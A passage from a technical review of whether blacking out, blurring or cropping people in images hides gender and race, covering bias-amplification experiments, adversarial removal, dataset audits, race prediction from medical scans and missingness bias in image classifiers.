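In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) trained VGG16, an older network, on COCO in three conditions: people visible, people under a noisy mask, and people fully masked. The network predicted gender as well as 66 kinds of object, so they could measure two effects separately. The first is how much a person's gender influences the predicted objects beyond what the data warrant. Full masking lowered this from 0.0009 to −0.0051, where a negative figure means a weaker link than in the data. The second is how much the objects influence the predicted gender, which rose from 0.0267 to 0.0491. With the person hidden, the network relied more on the surroundings,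 as one would expect if it were using leftover cues to gender. The noisy and full masks gave overlapping results over five runs, so the extra covering had no clear effect.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, repeated the design with a partial mask, a silhouette and a box, using VGG16 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network. They estimated how much of the transformer's gender prediction came from pixels outside the person. The share was 38% with the person visible, 45% with the silhouette masked and 52% with the box masked. The rise shows growing reliance on the background, as they say. But even with the whole box masked, nearly half of the credit went to the person's own area, where only the mask was visible. This is consistent with a mask cue but doesn't prove one, because methods that assign credit to pixels compare the image with some reference image, and they can credit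 a blank area simply for differing from it.

The rerun also casts doubt on the ranking of the covers. By the 2018 measure of amplification, Tokas and colleagues found 0.037 with people visible, 0.072 with the partial mask, 0.094 with the silhouette and 0.027 with the box. Amplification rose where Wang and colleagues had seen it fall, and dropped only with the box. On balanced data it never exceeded 0.003. The difference could be because the rerun kept only 12 kinds of object, which gives an attacker much less information, and its networks also had to predict gender. Tokas and colleagues attribute the result to the 2018 measure, which does not distinguish the influence of gender on object predictions from the reverse. Their own measure makes that distinction, and it rose with every step of masking, even on balanced data. The exact order of the covers in the table rests on one study, so gaps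 of under a point are weak evidence that one cover works better than another.

The best direct evidence on whether a network can learn from an edit comes from images in which people were replaced. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) cut people out of COCO photographs and used an image generator to fill the holes with synthetic people. One of their training sets combined each real photograph with an edited copy showing the other gender. COCO has more men than women, so most of the edited copies showed women. They then regenerated one random body part in each ordinary test photograph, leaving the true mix of men and women unchanged.

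A ResNet-50 trained on the combined set predicted 3.7 men for every woman on the untouched photographs, but 1.5 on the retouched ones. For Swin-T, a more recent network, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 0.6. Both networks had learned to associate traces of editing with women. When every training picture contained an edited person, the ResNet-50 ratio barely changed, from 1.9 to 1.8. A black box is far easier to detect than a generator's retouching, so unevenly applied covers could presumably become a cue in the same way.

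### Adversarial removal against methods that use the groups

Dehdashtian and colleagues cite the 2018 experiment as showing that modelling the sensitive attribute explicitly works better than hiding it. But adversarial removal has had mixed results compared with methods that take group membership into account during training.

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) built a test case from small pictures in ten classes. Five classes were 95% colour and the other five 95% greyscale, so that colour stood in for gender. An ordinary network trained on this mixture got 89.0% of colour test pictures right, while a network trained without any colour pictures got 93.0%. The first network did worse despite having more information to learn from, because it had learned to treat colour as a sign of certain classes.

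Averaged over colour and grey test pictures, two networks trained with adversarial removal scored 83.8% and 84.1%, below the ordinary network's 88.5%. Domain-independent training scored highest, at 92.0%. It uses one shared network with a separate output layer for each group, and each training picture adjusts only its own group's output layer. At test time the program adds the scores from both layers, so it does not need to know which group a new picture belongs to.

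Wang, Qinami and colleagues attribute the failure to redundant encoding, in which other features stand in for an attribute. Those features can be useful in themselves, as an applicant's job is to a bank. They also tested whether a network picks up information about the group even when its training data is not biased. A simple classifier could tell colour from grey pictures 82% of the time using the features of a network trained only on colour pictures. If features that are useful for the task also separate the groups, forcing the network to remove that separation will make it worse at the task.

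The result also held for gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with attributes such as "smiling". With men and women weighted equally, mAP was 74.7 for the ordinary network, 71.9 for adversarial removal and 76.3 for domain-independent training. Showing the network the rarer combinations of gender and attribute more often during training gave an mAP of 77.6, higher than all three.

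These figures appear to reverse the 2018 findings mostly because the two studies measured different things. Wang, Qinami and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on test data that give both groups equal weight, whereas the 2018 study measured how well an attacker could guess gender. Hirota and colleagues ran both methods on COCO and reported leakage alongside mAP. They weight each correct guess by the attacker's confidence, so their leakage figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

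| Network | Ordinary: leakage / mAP | Adversarial: leakage / mAP | Domain-independent: leakage / mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4 / 66.4 | 3.3 / 63.3 | 10.4 / 60.4 |
| Swin-T | 14.3 / 72.8 | 4.4 / 67.8 | 11.4 / 67.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.2 / 76.3 | 4.7 / 69.6 | 15.0 / 72.6 |

Adversarial removal hides gender much better than the other method, but it reduces accuracy more as the networks improve. The first column shows that the more accurate networks leaked more gender information, so the 2018 study's finding can't be dismissed on the grounds that ResNet-50 is an old network.

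Other measures favor different methods. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) measures how strongly combinations of labels are associated with one gender, and compares the predictions with the training data. On COCO, this kind of amplification rose from 14.5 to 17.1 with adversarial removal and fell to 12.6 with domain-independent training. Neither method helped on imSitu. Someone worried that outputs reveal gender would therefore choose a different method from someone worried about lower accuracy for women who repair cars. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software framework for comparing such methods, includes five that use group labels, one of which is domain-independent training. It does not include adversarial removal.

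The most recent test of adversarial removal on imSitu found a much smaller benefit than the 2018 study. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, used features from CLIP and the 2018 measure of amplification. Adversarial removal lowered amplification from 8.68% to 7.21%, a 17% reduction compared with 68% in the 2018 study. Accuracy fell from 44.10% to 42.83%. They left CLIP unchanged and debiased only the step from its features to the action labels, which may be why the method had less effect.

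One of Tong and colleagues' experiments is a close parallel, though it removed concepts rather than covering people. Their system describes each picture by how well it matches nearly 2,000 concepts, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", and then predicts the action from those matches. A language model rated the concepts for gender bias, and Tong and colleagues deleted the 46 most biased and retrained the system. Amplification did not improve. The retrained system leaked gender through the remaining concepts, most of which had no obvious connection with men or women. Deleting the concepts only at test time, without retraining, improved amplification by just 0.3 points.

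## Audits: what can still be predicted about gender and race after covering

Leakage measures how much gender information one classifier's answers reveal. An audit instead measures how much remains in the covered images themselves. Meister and colleagues applied one kind of cover to every image in a dataset, trained a new ResNet-50 to predict gender from the covered images, and tested it on other images covered the same way. They repeated this for each kind of cover.

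As in Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test, retraining the classifier on the altered images keeps its score from dropping just because the alterations are unfamiliar. A classifier that learns from the shape of the removed areas makes ROAR's results unreliable, but an audit should count this learning, because an outline that reveals gender is part of what the cover failed to hide.

The score is the AUC. Draw one image labelled female, $x_F$, and one labelled male, $x_M$, and let $s$ be the classifier's score for "female". Then, with ties counted as half,

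$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(s(x_F)>s(x_M)\big)$$

An AUC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 69.2% of the images in COCO have the label "male". A program that always answered "male" would reach that accuracy, but its AUC would be 50%. A high AUC shows that gender information remains after covering. Like leakage, AUC gives only a lower bound on how much remains.

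Meister and colleagues audited COCO and OpenImages, another widely used collection of labelled photographs. For COCO, they took gender from the captions, as earlier studies had, but required a gendered word in at least two of each image's five captions. These labels match annotators' direct judgements 85.4% of the time. For OpenImages, they used annotators' labels of perceived gender.

### What survives each cover

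| What the classifier receives | COCO AUC (%) | OpenImages AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4 | 81.1 |
| Face blacked out | 92.0 | 79.8 |
| Silhouette blacked out | 79.6 | – |
| Box blacked out | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| White silhouette on black | 74.8 | – |
| White box on black | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| List of objects in the picture | 75.4 | 63.3 |
| Average colour of the picture | 58.0 | 59.1 |

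Blacking out the face lowers the AUC by only 1.4 points on COCO and 1.3 on OpenImages. The face detectors may have missed some people, but a visible body is evidently enough for the prediction.

The white shapes on black are the most useful rows because they contain only the mask $M$, while a blacked-out photograph also contains the remaining pixels $R$. With silhouettes, the mask alone gives an AUC of 74.8%, and adding the surroundings raises it only to 79.6%. With boxes, the mask alone gives 58.0%, and adding the surroundings raises it to 70.8%. AUCs don't add up the way bits do, so these differences don't measure exactly how much each cue contributes. Still, a silhouette black-out fails largely because of the outline it leaves, while a box black-out fails largely because of what surrounds the box.

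The 2018 training experiment could not make this separation. The cover by itself predicts gender, which gives some support to the objection that covering adds a cue of its own. An audit can't show whether a classifier trained to find benches and handbags would use that cue.

A silhouette shows posture, which can help predict gender. When Meister and colleagues gave the classifier only the positions of 17 points on the body, such as joints, the AUC was 64.8%. It was 58.0% when they also scaled every figure to the same area and centred it. The figures scored as most male were small and jumping or playing a sport, while those scored as most female were large and standing still.

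A box shows only size, proportions and position. The position of its centre alone predicts gender barely better than chance, with an AUC of 51.5%. Size is more informative. In COCO, people labelled female fill 18% of the image area on average, and people labelled male fill 13%. This is the reverse of the earlier invented example, where men's boxes were taller because men are taller, presumably because COCO's photographs show women from closer up. Hiding more of the body doesn't remove this cue. A box of fixed size would, but it would have to be big enough to cover the largest person in the dataset, so it would hide most of the scene around everyone else.

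### Gender in the objects and colours

For the object list, Meister and colleagues used a much simpler program, a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each input. Its only inputs were whether each of COCO's 80 object types was present, and it reached 75.4%. Skateboards, ties and snowboards counted most towards "male", and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears towards "female". With only the 14 most gendered objects, it reached 72.1%. It still reached 66.8% with 30 objects chosen at random and 58.0% with ten, so deleting a few stereotyped items from the list would not solve the problem.

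A perfect object classifier would output exactly this list, so gender can be predicted from the correct answers, as it was from the true labels in the 2018 experiment. Any cover that reduced gender prediction to chance would also have to make the classifier's answers wrong.

The weights for OpenImages are harder to interpret. Tiaras and bathtubs point towards "male", and shotguns, goats and ducks towards "female". Many of these objects are probably rare, so a few pictures could determine their weights. Meister and colleagues attribute the lower AUC on OpenImages to uneven labelling, with 3.7 objects labelled per training image and 7.7 per test image.

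Colour is a weaker but very persistent cue. The average red, green and blue values of each picture are enough to predict gender with an AUC of 58.0% on COCO. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many men appear on grassy sports fields, while many women appear close up and have lighter skin. They also shrank the photographs. At 28 by 28 pixels, colour images still gave 61.9% but grey ones only 51.9%, so shapes had stopped helping by that point. At 7 by 7 pixels, colour images still gave 59.2% on COCO and 63.9% on OpenImages.

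This audit used only solid fills to cover people, so its shrinking experiment is the closest it comes to testing blur. The experiment shrank the whole picture rather than just the person, so it doesn't measure how much a blurred silhouette reveals. It does suggest that a blur strong enough to destroy every shape would leave a usable colour cue.

### How far the results carry over

The COCO results changed little when the method was varied. Covering people in white instead of black changed no COCO result by more than 1.5 points. Using equal numbers of men and women lowered the silhouette result from 79.4% to 78.1% and the box result from 70.7% to 69.4%. Starting from a network pretrained on images without people gave 75.8% for silhouettes and 68.6% for boxes.

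Meister and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on the other:

| Trained on → tested on | Whole photograph | Box blacked out | White box on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO → COCO | 93.4 | 70.7 | 58.3 |
| COCO → OpenImages | 91.2 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| OpenImages → OpenImages | 81.2 | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| OpenImages → COCO | 76.4 | 57.9 | 54.4 |

Every score stays above chance, so both the mask cue and the leftover cue exist outside the dataset in which the classifier learned them. The leftover cue seems to be partly specific to its dataset. A classifier trained on boxed-out COCO photographs scores ten points lower on OpenImages than on COCO, whereas one trained on the white boxes scores slightly higher. Classifiers trained on OpenImages score about five points lower on COCO with either cue.

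In the first column, the classifier trained on COCO scores ten points higher on whole OpenImages photographs than the one trained on OpenImages itself, so the OpenImages figures must understate how much gender information the pictures contain. Another result supports this conclusion. When Meister and colleagues blacked out everything outside the person's box in OpenImages, the AUC rose from 81.1% to 89.6%. Covering the background made an existing cue easier to learn by marking where the person was.

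### What adversarial removal takes out

Meister and colleagues then retrained the image-level version of adversarial removal (the learned black-out described in the previous section) on COCO and measured where it removed pixels from test photographs. Of the removed pixels, 76.8% were in the background and the rest were on people. On average, the method hid 20.4% of a picture's background. They conclude that a method meant to hide gender removes much of the scene that an object classifier needs.

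The 76.8% is less striking than it sounds, because most of a photograph is background. If one person's box fills 13% to 18% of a picture, more than 80% of pixels removed at random would fall outside it. The learned mask therefore favours people only slightly. The objects it touched most often were giraffes, trains, elephants, buses and horses. Meister and colleagues suggest that people may be interacting with these, as when riding a horse, but all five are so large that almost any mask would touch them. The 76.8% also doesn't apply to the version that worked best in 2018, which acted on the network's internal features and removed no pixels.

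### What a "gender" classifier predicts

Classifiers can predict "gender" from an outline, a list of objects or a 7-by-7 patchwork, which raises the question of what they have learned. Meister and colleagues call their classifier's target "a nearly incoherent concept". They suggest the output may really mean "the gender expression of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella", or of the person most likely to be running. With silhouettes blacked out, their classifier associated city streets with "female" and athletic scenes with "male".

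The argument is strong for covered images and weaker for whole ones. When the person is visible, the classifier is more confident about pictures that break the stereotype, such as a woman playing tennis, so it must be using more than the tennis court. Its AUC is also 91.2% on a dataset it wasn't trained on. It may be predicting a crude, binary idea of how people look, but that idea is fairly consistent. When a box covers the person, the AUC on the same test is 60.7%, and the output labeled "gender" is little more than a guess from the scene and the framing.

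This changes how the leakage figures should be read, because an attacker that predicts gender from the outputs of a classifier trained on covered images may be relying only on signs that the picture shows a sport. A correct "snowboard" label provides the same cue, and bias amplification is meant to discount such cues.

### Race in medical scans

The best-known audit for race, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), trained standard image networks to predict from X-rays and other scans whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe that race is almost impossible to see in a scan. The three main datasets held over 200,000 chest X-rays each, from three hospital systems.

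Networks predicting race from X-rays reached AUCs of 96.9% to 99.2% when trained and tested on images from the same dataset, and 91.4% to 98.3% when tested on X-rays from another hospital. AUCs were 87% to 96% per patient for chest CT scans and 81% for mammograms. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached only 66% on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues think this lower result may reflect how that group trained its network.

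The researchers then tested whether build, disease or bone density could explain the predictions. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 55%, and disease labels alone with 61% at most. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 65%. To remove the information in dense bone, the researchers cut off the brightest pixels, but the AUC for Black patients was still 96%. Training on data with an equal distribution of diseases lowered the AUC more, to 75%, though balancing data this way often means discarding much of it.

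### Why there was no region to cover

The experiments most relevant to covering divided each chest X-ray into a grid of nine squares. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports that blacking out any one square and retraining left an AUC of 90% or 91%, compared with 94% for the same type of network on whole images. A square that is in the same place in every image carries no mask cue, so all of the remaining performance came from leftover cue.

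The reverse experiment kept only one of the nine squares. The squares in the top row gave 87% or 88%, those in the middle row 81% or 82%, and those in the bottom row 75%, 60% and 75%. Gichoya and colleagues describe one ninth of the image as almost as good as the whole in most cases, which overstates the results for the middle row and is wrong for the bottom row. Covering one square fails because several others each contain most of the information, and covering all of them would leave no X-ray.

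The preprint also reports AUCs of 85% to 87% with the lungs covered and 68% to 74% with everything except the lungs covered. Hiding the area that had mattered most to the race classifier still left an AUC of 67% or more. The network in these tests had trained on intact images, so some of the drop must come from its unfamiliarity with covered images rather than from lost information. The same applies to blurred test images, which gave AUCs of 64% to 72%.

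Race was also hard to trace to one level of detail. A low-pass filter removes fine texture and keeps broad shapes, much as a blur does, while a high-pass filter keeps only the texture. Networks retrained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images were badly degraded. With strong high-pass filtering, they predicted it well even from images that the radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. In the preprint, networks still predicted race with AUCs of 63% to 66% from images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

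Some of the information may not be tied to any particular part of the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work in which race could be identified from just the count of pixels at each level of grey, with all anatomy discarded. A black patch would change this count but leave most of it intact.

The way a hospital takes the image may also matter. Gichoya and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their results, because two of their datasets each came from a single hospital that used the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) casts doubt on that presumption. One such parameter is the view, which is set by whether the beam enters through the patient's chest or back. Hospitals often send the beam through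 the chest first when patients are too ill to stand. Sutariya and Petersen list view among the major contributors to race recognition. View affects the whole image, so covering part of the image would not hide it.

Race prediction also works better on some types of scan than others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well and did not transfer reliably between institutions. Known differences between the patient groups seemed to explain the networks' limited success in predicting race.

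### When the cue has a location

Heart MRI scans give different results from chest X-rays. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used scans of 218 Black and 218 White people matched by age and sex, so guessing would be right half the time. A classifier given the full images identified race with 95.9% accuracy. Accuracy was still 91.3% with the heart blurred out, but fell to 55.4%, close to chance, when the image was cropped tightly to the heart. Heat maps of what the classifier used highlighted fat under the skin and imaging artefacts such as faint echoes of the body's outline.

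In these heart images, most of the cue to race was outside the part that doctors need, and cropping removed it. In photographs of people doing things, by contrast, the person provides both the cue and the evidence of what they are doing. Even so, when Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues trained programs to trace the heart on cropped images, the difference in tracing quality between Black and White patients shrank but did not disappear.

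The study also tested a mask alone. Given only the hand-traced outlines of the heart chambers, the classifier identified race correctly 74.2% of the time. This test is the equivalent for race of Meister and colleagues' white silhouettes. It also casts doubt on the 55.4% accuracy for cropped images, because a cropped image still contains the heart's outline and should reveal at least as much as the outline alone. Part of the difference may be due to the heart's position in the full scan, which cropping removes. Apart from that, the classifier, trained on only 352 people, failed to find information that was in the cropped images.

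In 2026, Sutariya and Petersen compared untouched chest X-rays with three kinds of preprocessing: blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping to a box around the lungs, and evening out local contrast. They trained networks to diagnose disease, froze them, and measured how well an added layer could predict race from the networks' internal features. This measures how much information about race the networks retained, not how much the X-rays contain, which helps explain why their AUCs are far below 98%.

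| Preprocessing | Race AUC, same hospital | Race AUC, new hospital | Diagnosis AUC, new hospital | Diagnosis gap between races, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 62.3 | 74.2 | 7.8 |
| Lung mask | 63.0 | 56.6 | 69.6 | 7.9 |
| Lung crop | 64.1 | 59.3 | 73.8 | 6.8 |
| Contrast adjustment | 64.2 | 62.4 | 73.8 | 7.1 |

They recommend cropping, which reduced race prediction at the new hospital with little loss in diagnosis. They tried it partly because a mask creates abrupt edges that a network might use as a shortcut, the same objection raised to masks in photographs. The benefit is modest, though, since neither masking nor cropping made a real difference to race prediction at the hospital that supplied the training data. A lower score at a new hospital could mean that the network holds less information about race, or only that what the added layer learned transfers badly.

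### Race in ordinary photographs

None of these studies measures how well race can be predicted from ordinary photographs in which people have been covered. Meister and colleagues audited only gender. The medical studies used images that don't show skin colour, so they offer indirect evidence about photographs at best.

It isn't obvious whether race is easier to predict from X-rays or from photographs with the people blacked out. Skin is a strong cue to race in a photograph, and a silhouette black-out hides all of it, whereas an X-ray has no such region to cover. But photographs have backgrounds, and if a dataset's pictures of Black and White people come from different countries or kinds of event, race will be predictable from the scene, just as gender is predictable from sports fields.

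Meister and colleagues' design would need only new labels to work for race. But the same AUC would mean something different for race than for gender, because race labels are less reliable and no classifier can match inconsistent labels perfectly.

### Is it harmful that gender or race can be predicted?

An audit measures whether information is present, and critics can fairly reply that its presence alone does no harm. Meister and colleagues agree, writing that AUC is not a fairness measure, that the gender cues they found are not necessarily harmful, and that a network trained for another task may never learn them. Gichoya and colleagues also say that the ability to predict race "is itself not the issue of importance". They worry that a diagnostic network could use race to make worse decisions about Black patients, and that a radiologist looking at the same scan would have no way of noticing.

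They go beyond their evidence when they add that networks "appear to make use of this capability". Their study established no new disparity in diagnosis. It combined race prediction with disparities that others had reported, and finding both in the same kind of network doesn't show that one causes the other. Sutariya and Petersen insist on distinguishing between encoding race and using it. They cite Glocker and colleagues, whose *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* compared disease networks with a network trained only on everyday images. By their account, the disease networks encoded race to a similar degree, which suggests that they had learned little or nothing extra about race as a shortcut.

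Other findings do link how well a model encodes demographics to how unequally it performs across groups. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) came from a group that included some of the researchers behind the race study. According to MIT's account, which Everyday AI reposted, the networks that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest "fairness gaps". *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a large chest X-ray model encoded race far better than radiologists could recognise it, and missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients. These correlations make the shortcut explanation more plausible, but a third factor, such as the mix of patients, could produce both the encoding and the errors.

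In Sutariya and Petersen's results for the new hospital, hiding race better did not make the diagnoses more equal. The lung mask reduced race prediction more than any other method, but the gap in diagnosis between races was almost unchanged, at 7.9 points compared with 7.8.

The largest recent study suggests why the two can come apart. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model differed significantly between races in AUC for disease, meaning how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones. The errors appeared when the models turned scores into decisions. A model reports disease if its score reaches a threshold $t$, which is the same for everyone. Suppose group B's scores are all higher than group A's by an amount $\delta$. Then the false positive rate,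 the share of healthy patients flagged as sick, is

$$\mathrm{FPR}_B(t)=\mathrm{FPR}_A(t-\delta)$$

Group B in effect faces a lower threshold, so it gets more false alarms and fewer missed diagnoses, although the ranking within each group is equally good. The false positive rate differed significantly between races in 107 of the 117 models at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays. At the other hospital, it differed significantly in 54 models, with a median difference of 6 per 100.

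The pattern persisted when Lotfinia and colleagues trained image networks on race-balanced data or on reports with demographic terms deleted, and it even appeared in a network with random weights. Deleting race from the training text, which is comparable to covering it in an image, therefore did not remove the pattern. They suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining anything, though they did not test whether this removes the difference. Lotter's results are somewhat encouraging, since separate thresholds for the two X-ray views reduced a racial difference in missed diagnoses.

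This fits the advice of Meister and colleagues to take the attribute into account instead of hiding it. A hospital cannot find a difference of 12 false alarms per 100 patients without knowing which patients belong to which group. For photographs, Meister and colleagues suggest breaking down results by scene as well as by gender, to catch a system that fails on women only in certain scenes, such as sports stadiums. They propose that the people affected help decide which cues to tolerate, because some differences between pictures of men and women reflect history or culture and others are insulting stereotypes.

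Their audit supports only half of that advice, because it shows that covering people leaves gender predictable but doesn't test whether attribute-aware methods work better. The evidence for those methods comes from training experiments, where the results depended on the measure used. Corrections that use group labels may also work less well in new settings. Lotfinia and colleagues cite research by Yang and colleagues in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, in which models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data. A hospital that buys such a model would have to check its fairness again on its own patients.

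## Tests on trained models: reactions to blacked-out and blurred regions

In the audits, researchers trained a new classifier on covered images. If a team covers people only once a system is in use, the model receives black shapes that were absent from its training images. Hooker and colleagues had shown that image damage a model has not seen in training can ruin its accuracy. Later experiments examined which wrong answers models give and whether the cover itself causes them.

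### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Researchers often test a classifier by hiding part of an image and checking whether the prediction changes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how this can go wrong with a photograph of a flatworm that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. When they blacked out small squares at random, the prediction changed to "crossword puzzle". When they chose the squares differently, it changed to "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". A grid of black squares resembles a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the squares rather than the visible parts of the worm. The researchers call this distortion missingness bias.

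"Missingness Bias in Model Debugging" measured how removing parts of an image changes a classifier's answers. It divided each of 10,000 ImageNet test photographs into a 14-by-14 grid and removed more and more squares, either at random, starting with those that mattered most to a ResNet-50, or starting with those that mattered least. ImageNet has about the same number of test pictures in each class, so a good classifier's answers should be spread evenly over the classes. With half the squares blacked out at random, the ResNet-50's answers were instead concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

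Individual answers also changed quickly, even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first. To check whether the new answers were sensible, they measured how close these were to the old ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For a half-hidden flatworm, "sea slug" is a reasonable answer but "crossword puzzle" is not. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the ResNet-50's new answers had little to do with the picture.

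Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave much the same results as black. Blurring the squares reduced the bias without removing it, but a blurred square still contains some of the original picture. Jain and colleagues could roughly tell what was in a photograph even after blurring all of it. For anyone trying to hide gender, blurring therefore causes less bias than blacking out but also hides less.

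Retraining worked much better. A new ResNet-50 trained on images with a random half of the squares blacked out kept the same predictions far more often on covered test images.

### Dropping patches instead of painting over them

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a continuous grid of pixels. The grid can't have holes, so something has to fill the covered area. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Its later layers compare tokens with one another and accept any number of them, so a programmer can remove part of an image by deleting the tokens for that part instead of giving the network a black square.

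Jain and colleagues tested this on ViT-S, a vision transformer about the same size as ResNet-50. With tokens deleted, its answers stayed evenly spread over the classes and usually didn't change. When they did, the new answers were mostly still related to the picture. Retraining made almost no difference. ViT-S also did much better than ResNet-50 when both received black squares, though not as well as it did with deleted tokens. So part of the advantage comes from the type of network and part from deleting tokens instead of blacking out patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast in a handful of example pictures.

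Black patches can still mislead a vision transformer, however. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe one trained on brain scans that correctly answered "tumor" for a whole scan. It switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after covering. If $p_k$ is the share of intact images that get answer $k$, and $q_k$ the share of covered images that do, the bias is

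$$\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

If a model classifies half of the intact scans as healthy and 78% of the covered ones, the bias is about 0.17. A bias of zero doesn't mean that covering had no effect, because equal numbers of answers could have changed in each direction.

Their remedy adjusts the model's output scores without changing the model, using a simple linear formula fitted so that answers for covered images match those for intact ones. On one set of medical images, this reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. In the two-answer example, a bias of 0.009 would mean calling 57% of covered scans healthy. The correction takes little computation and needs only the model's scores. It worked best with a separate formula for each amount of covering, since the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is hidden.

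That dependence could turn missingness bias into a gender bias. Meister and colleagues found that people labelled female in COCO fill more of the image on average than people labelled male. If larger covers cause more false answers, a model would give more false answers on pictures of women, even if the size of the cover were its only information about gender.

### From scattered squares to covered people

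Jain and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to covering people for fairness. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S to list the objects in COCO photographs, then removed the people from 21,634 images. They removed everything inside each person's box except where it overlapped the box of another object, so a labelled cup in someone's hand would stay visible. For each image they compared the list of objects before and after. Leaving out "person", the score is

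$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two lists. If a model lists a bench, a handbag and a dog before covering, and a bench, a dog and a suitcase afterwards, two of the four objects appear in both lists and the score is 0.5.

The ResNet-50's lists changed more than the ViT-S's. This is good evidence that blacking out a person can change a model's predictions about the rest of the picture, but it doesn't show how much of the change is error. If a model used the rider as evidence for a half-hidden skateboard, its confidence in the skateboard should fall once the rider is gone. The score also compares a model's lists with each other, not with the correct labels. The ResNet-50 received black pixels while the ViT-S had its tokens deleted, so the test varied both the model and the removal method.

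The crossword answers probably don't carry over to blacked-out people. They depend on ImageNet having classes that look like scattered black squares, and a single solid human shape doesn't look like any of them. The bias was also weaker with very large squares, though it remained strong when the researchers blacked out irregular regions that followed the contours of the image. A model might mistake a black silhouette for a coat or a shadow, depending on which classes it was trained to recognize.

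The success of retraining only partly applies to covering people. A team that covers people in both training and use should largely avoid the problem of unfamiliar black shapes, because the network will have seen them in training. But Jain and colleagues placed their training squares at random, so the squares carried no mask cue. A network trained on covers that follow people could learn that cue.

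Deleting tokens doesn't remove the mask cue either. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the gaps still form the outline of a person. A network trained on such images could in principle learn from that outline, as Meister and colleagues' classifier learned from white silhouettes.

### Measuring gender bias on altered photographs

Missingness bias also matters when measuring gender bias, because some tests black out or blur parts of the picture. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) studied four gender-labeled photo collections: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They began with an audit much like Meister and colleagues', training classifiers to predict gender from one kind of cue at a time. With equal numbers of men and women, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

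| Accuracy (%) | Colour | Lighting | List of objects | Person blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| PHASE | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

They attribute the accuracies in the last column, 58.3% to 66.3%, to the background. But a photograph with a blacked-out person also contains the mask, so these accuracies combine the cues left in the photograph with cues from the mask itself. The mask's contribution could be large for MIAP, which comes from OpenImages. In the OpenImages audit, white boxes on a black background predicted gender almost as well as photographs with the boxes blacked out.

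Hirota and colleagues then altered the photographs and measured how the models' bias scores changed. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects other than people, or applied one of three strengths of blur to everything except the person. For comparison, they shifted the colours or changed the brightness.

They tested six generative vision-language models, which produce text, with 81 questions about personality, skills and jobs, such as "Is this person selfish?" The models could answer yes, no or unsure. If $y_m$ is the share of "yes" answers for pictures of men, and $y_w$ the share for pictures of women, the bias score is

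$$\mathrm{YGap}=y_m-y_w$$

A YGap of −0.0113 means the model answered "yes" 1.13 percentage points more often for women. Averaging over many questions can hide gaps on individual questions, since a preference for men as engineers can cancel out a preference for women as nurses.

The other five models were versions of CLIP. For each of 182 prompts, such as "A photo of a doctor", the researchers took the 1,000 best-matching pictures from a collection with equal numbers of men and women. With $\phi_g$ as the share of those pictures showing gender $g$, the score is

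$$\mathrm{MaxSkew}=\max_g\ln\frac{\phi_g}{1/2}$$

The score is zero for an even split. The smallest CLIP model scored 0.126 on COCO-gender, about what a split of 57% to 43% would give.

### Large percentages from small gaps

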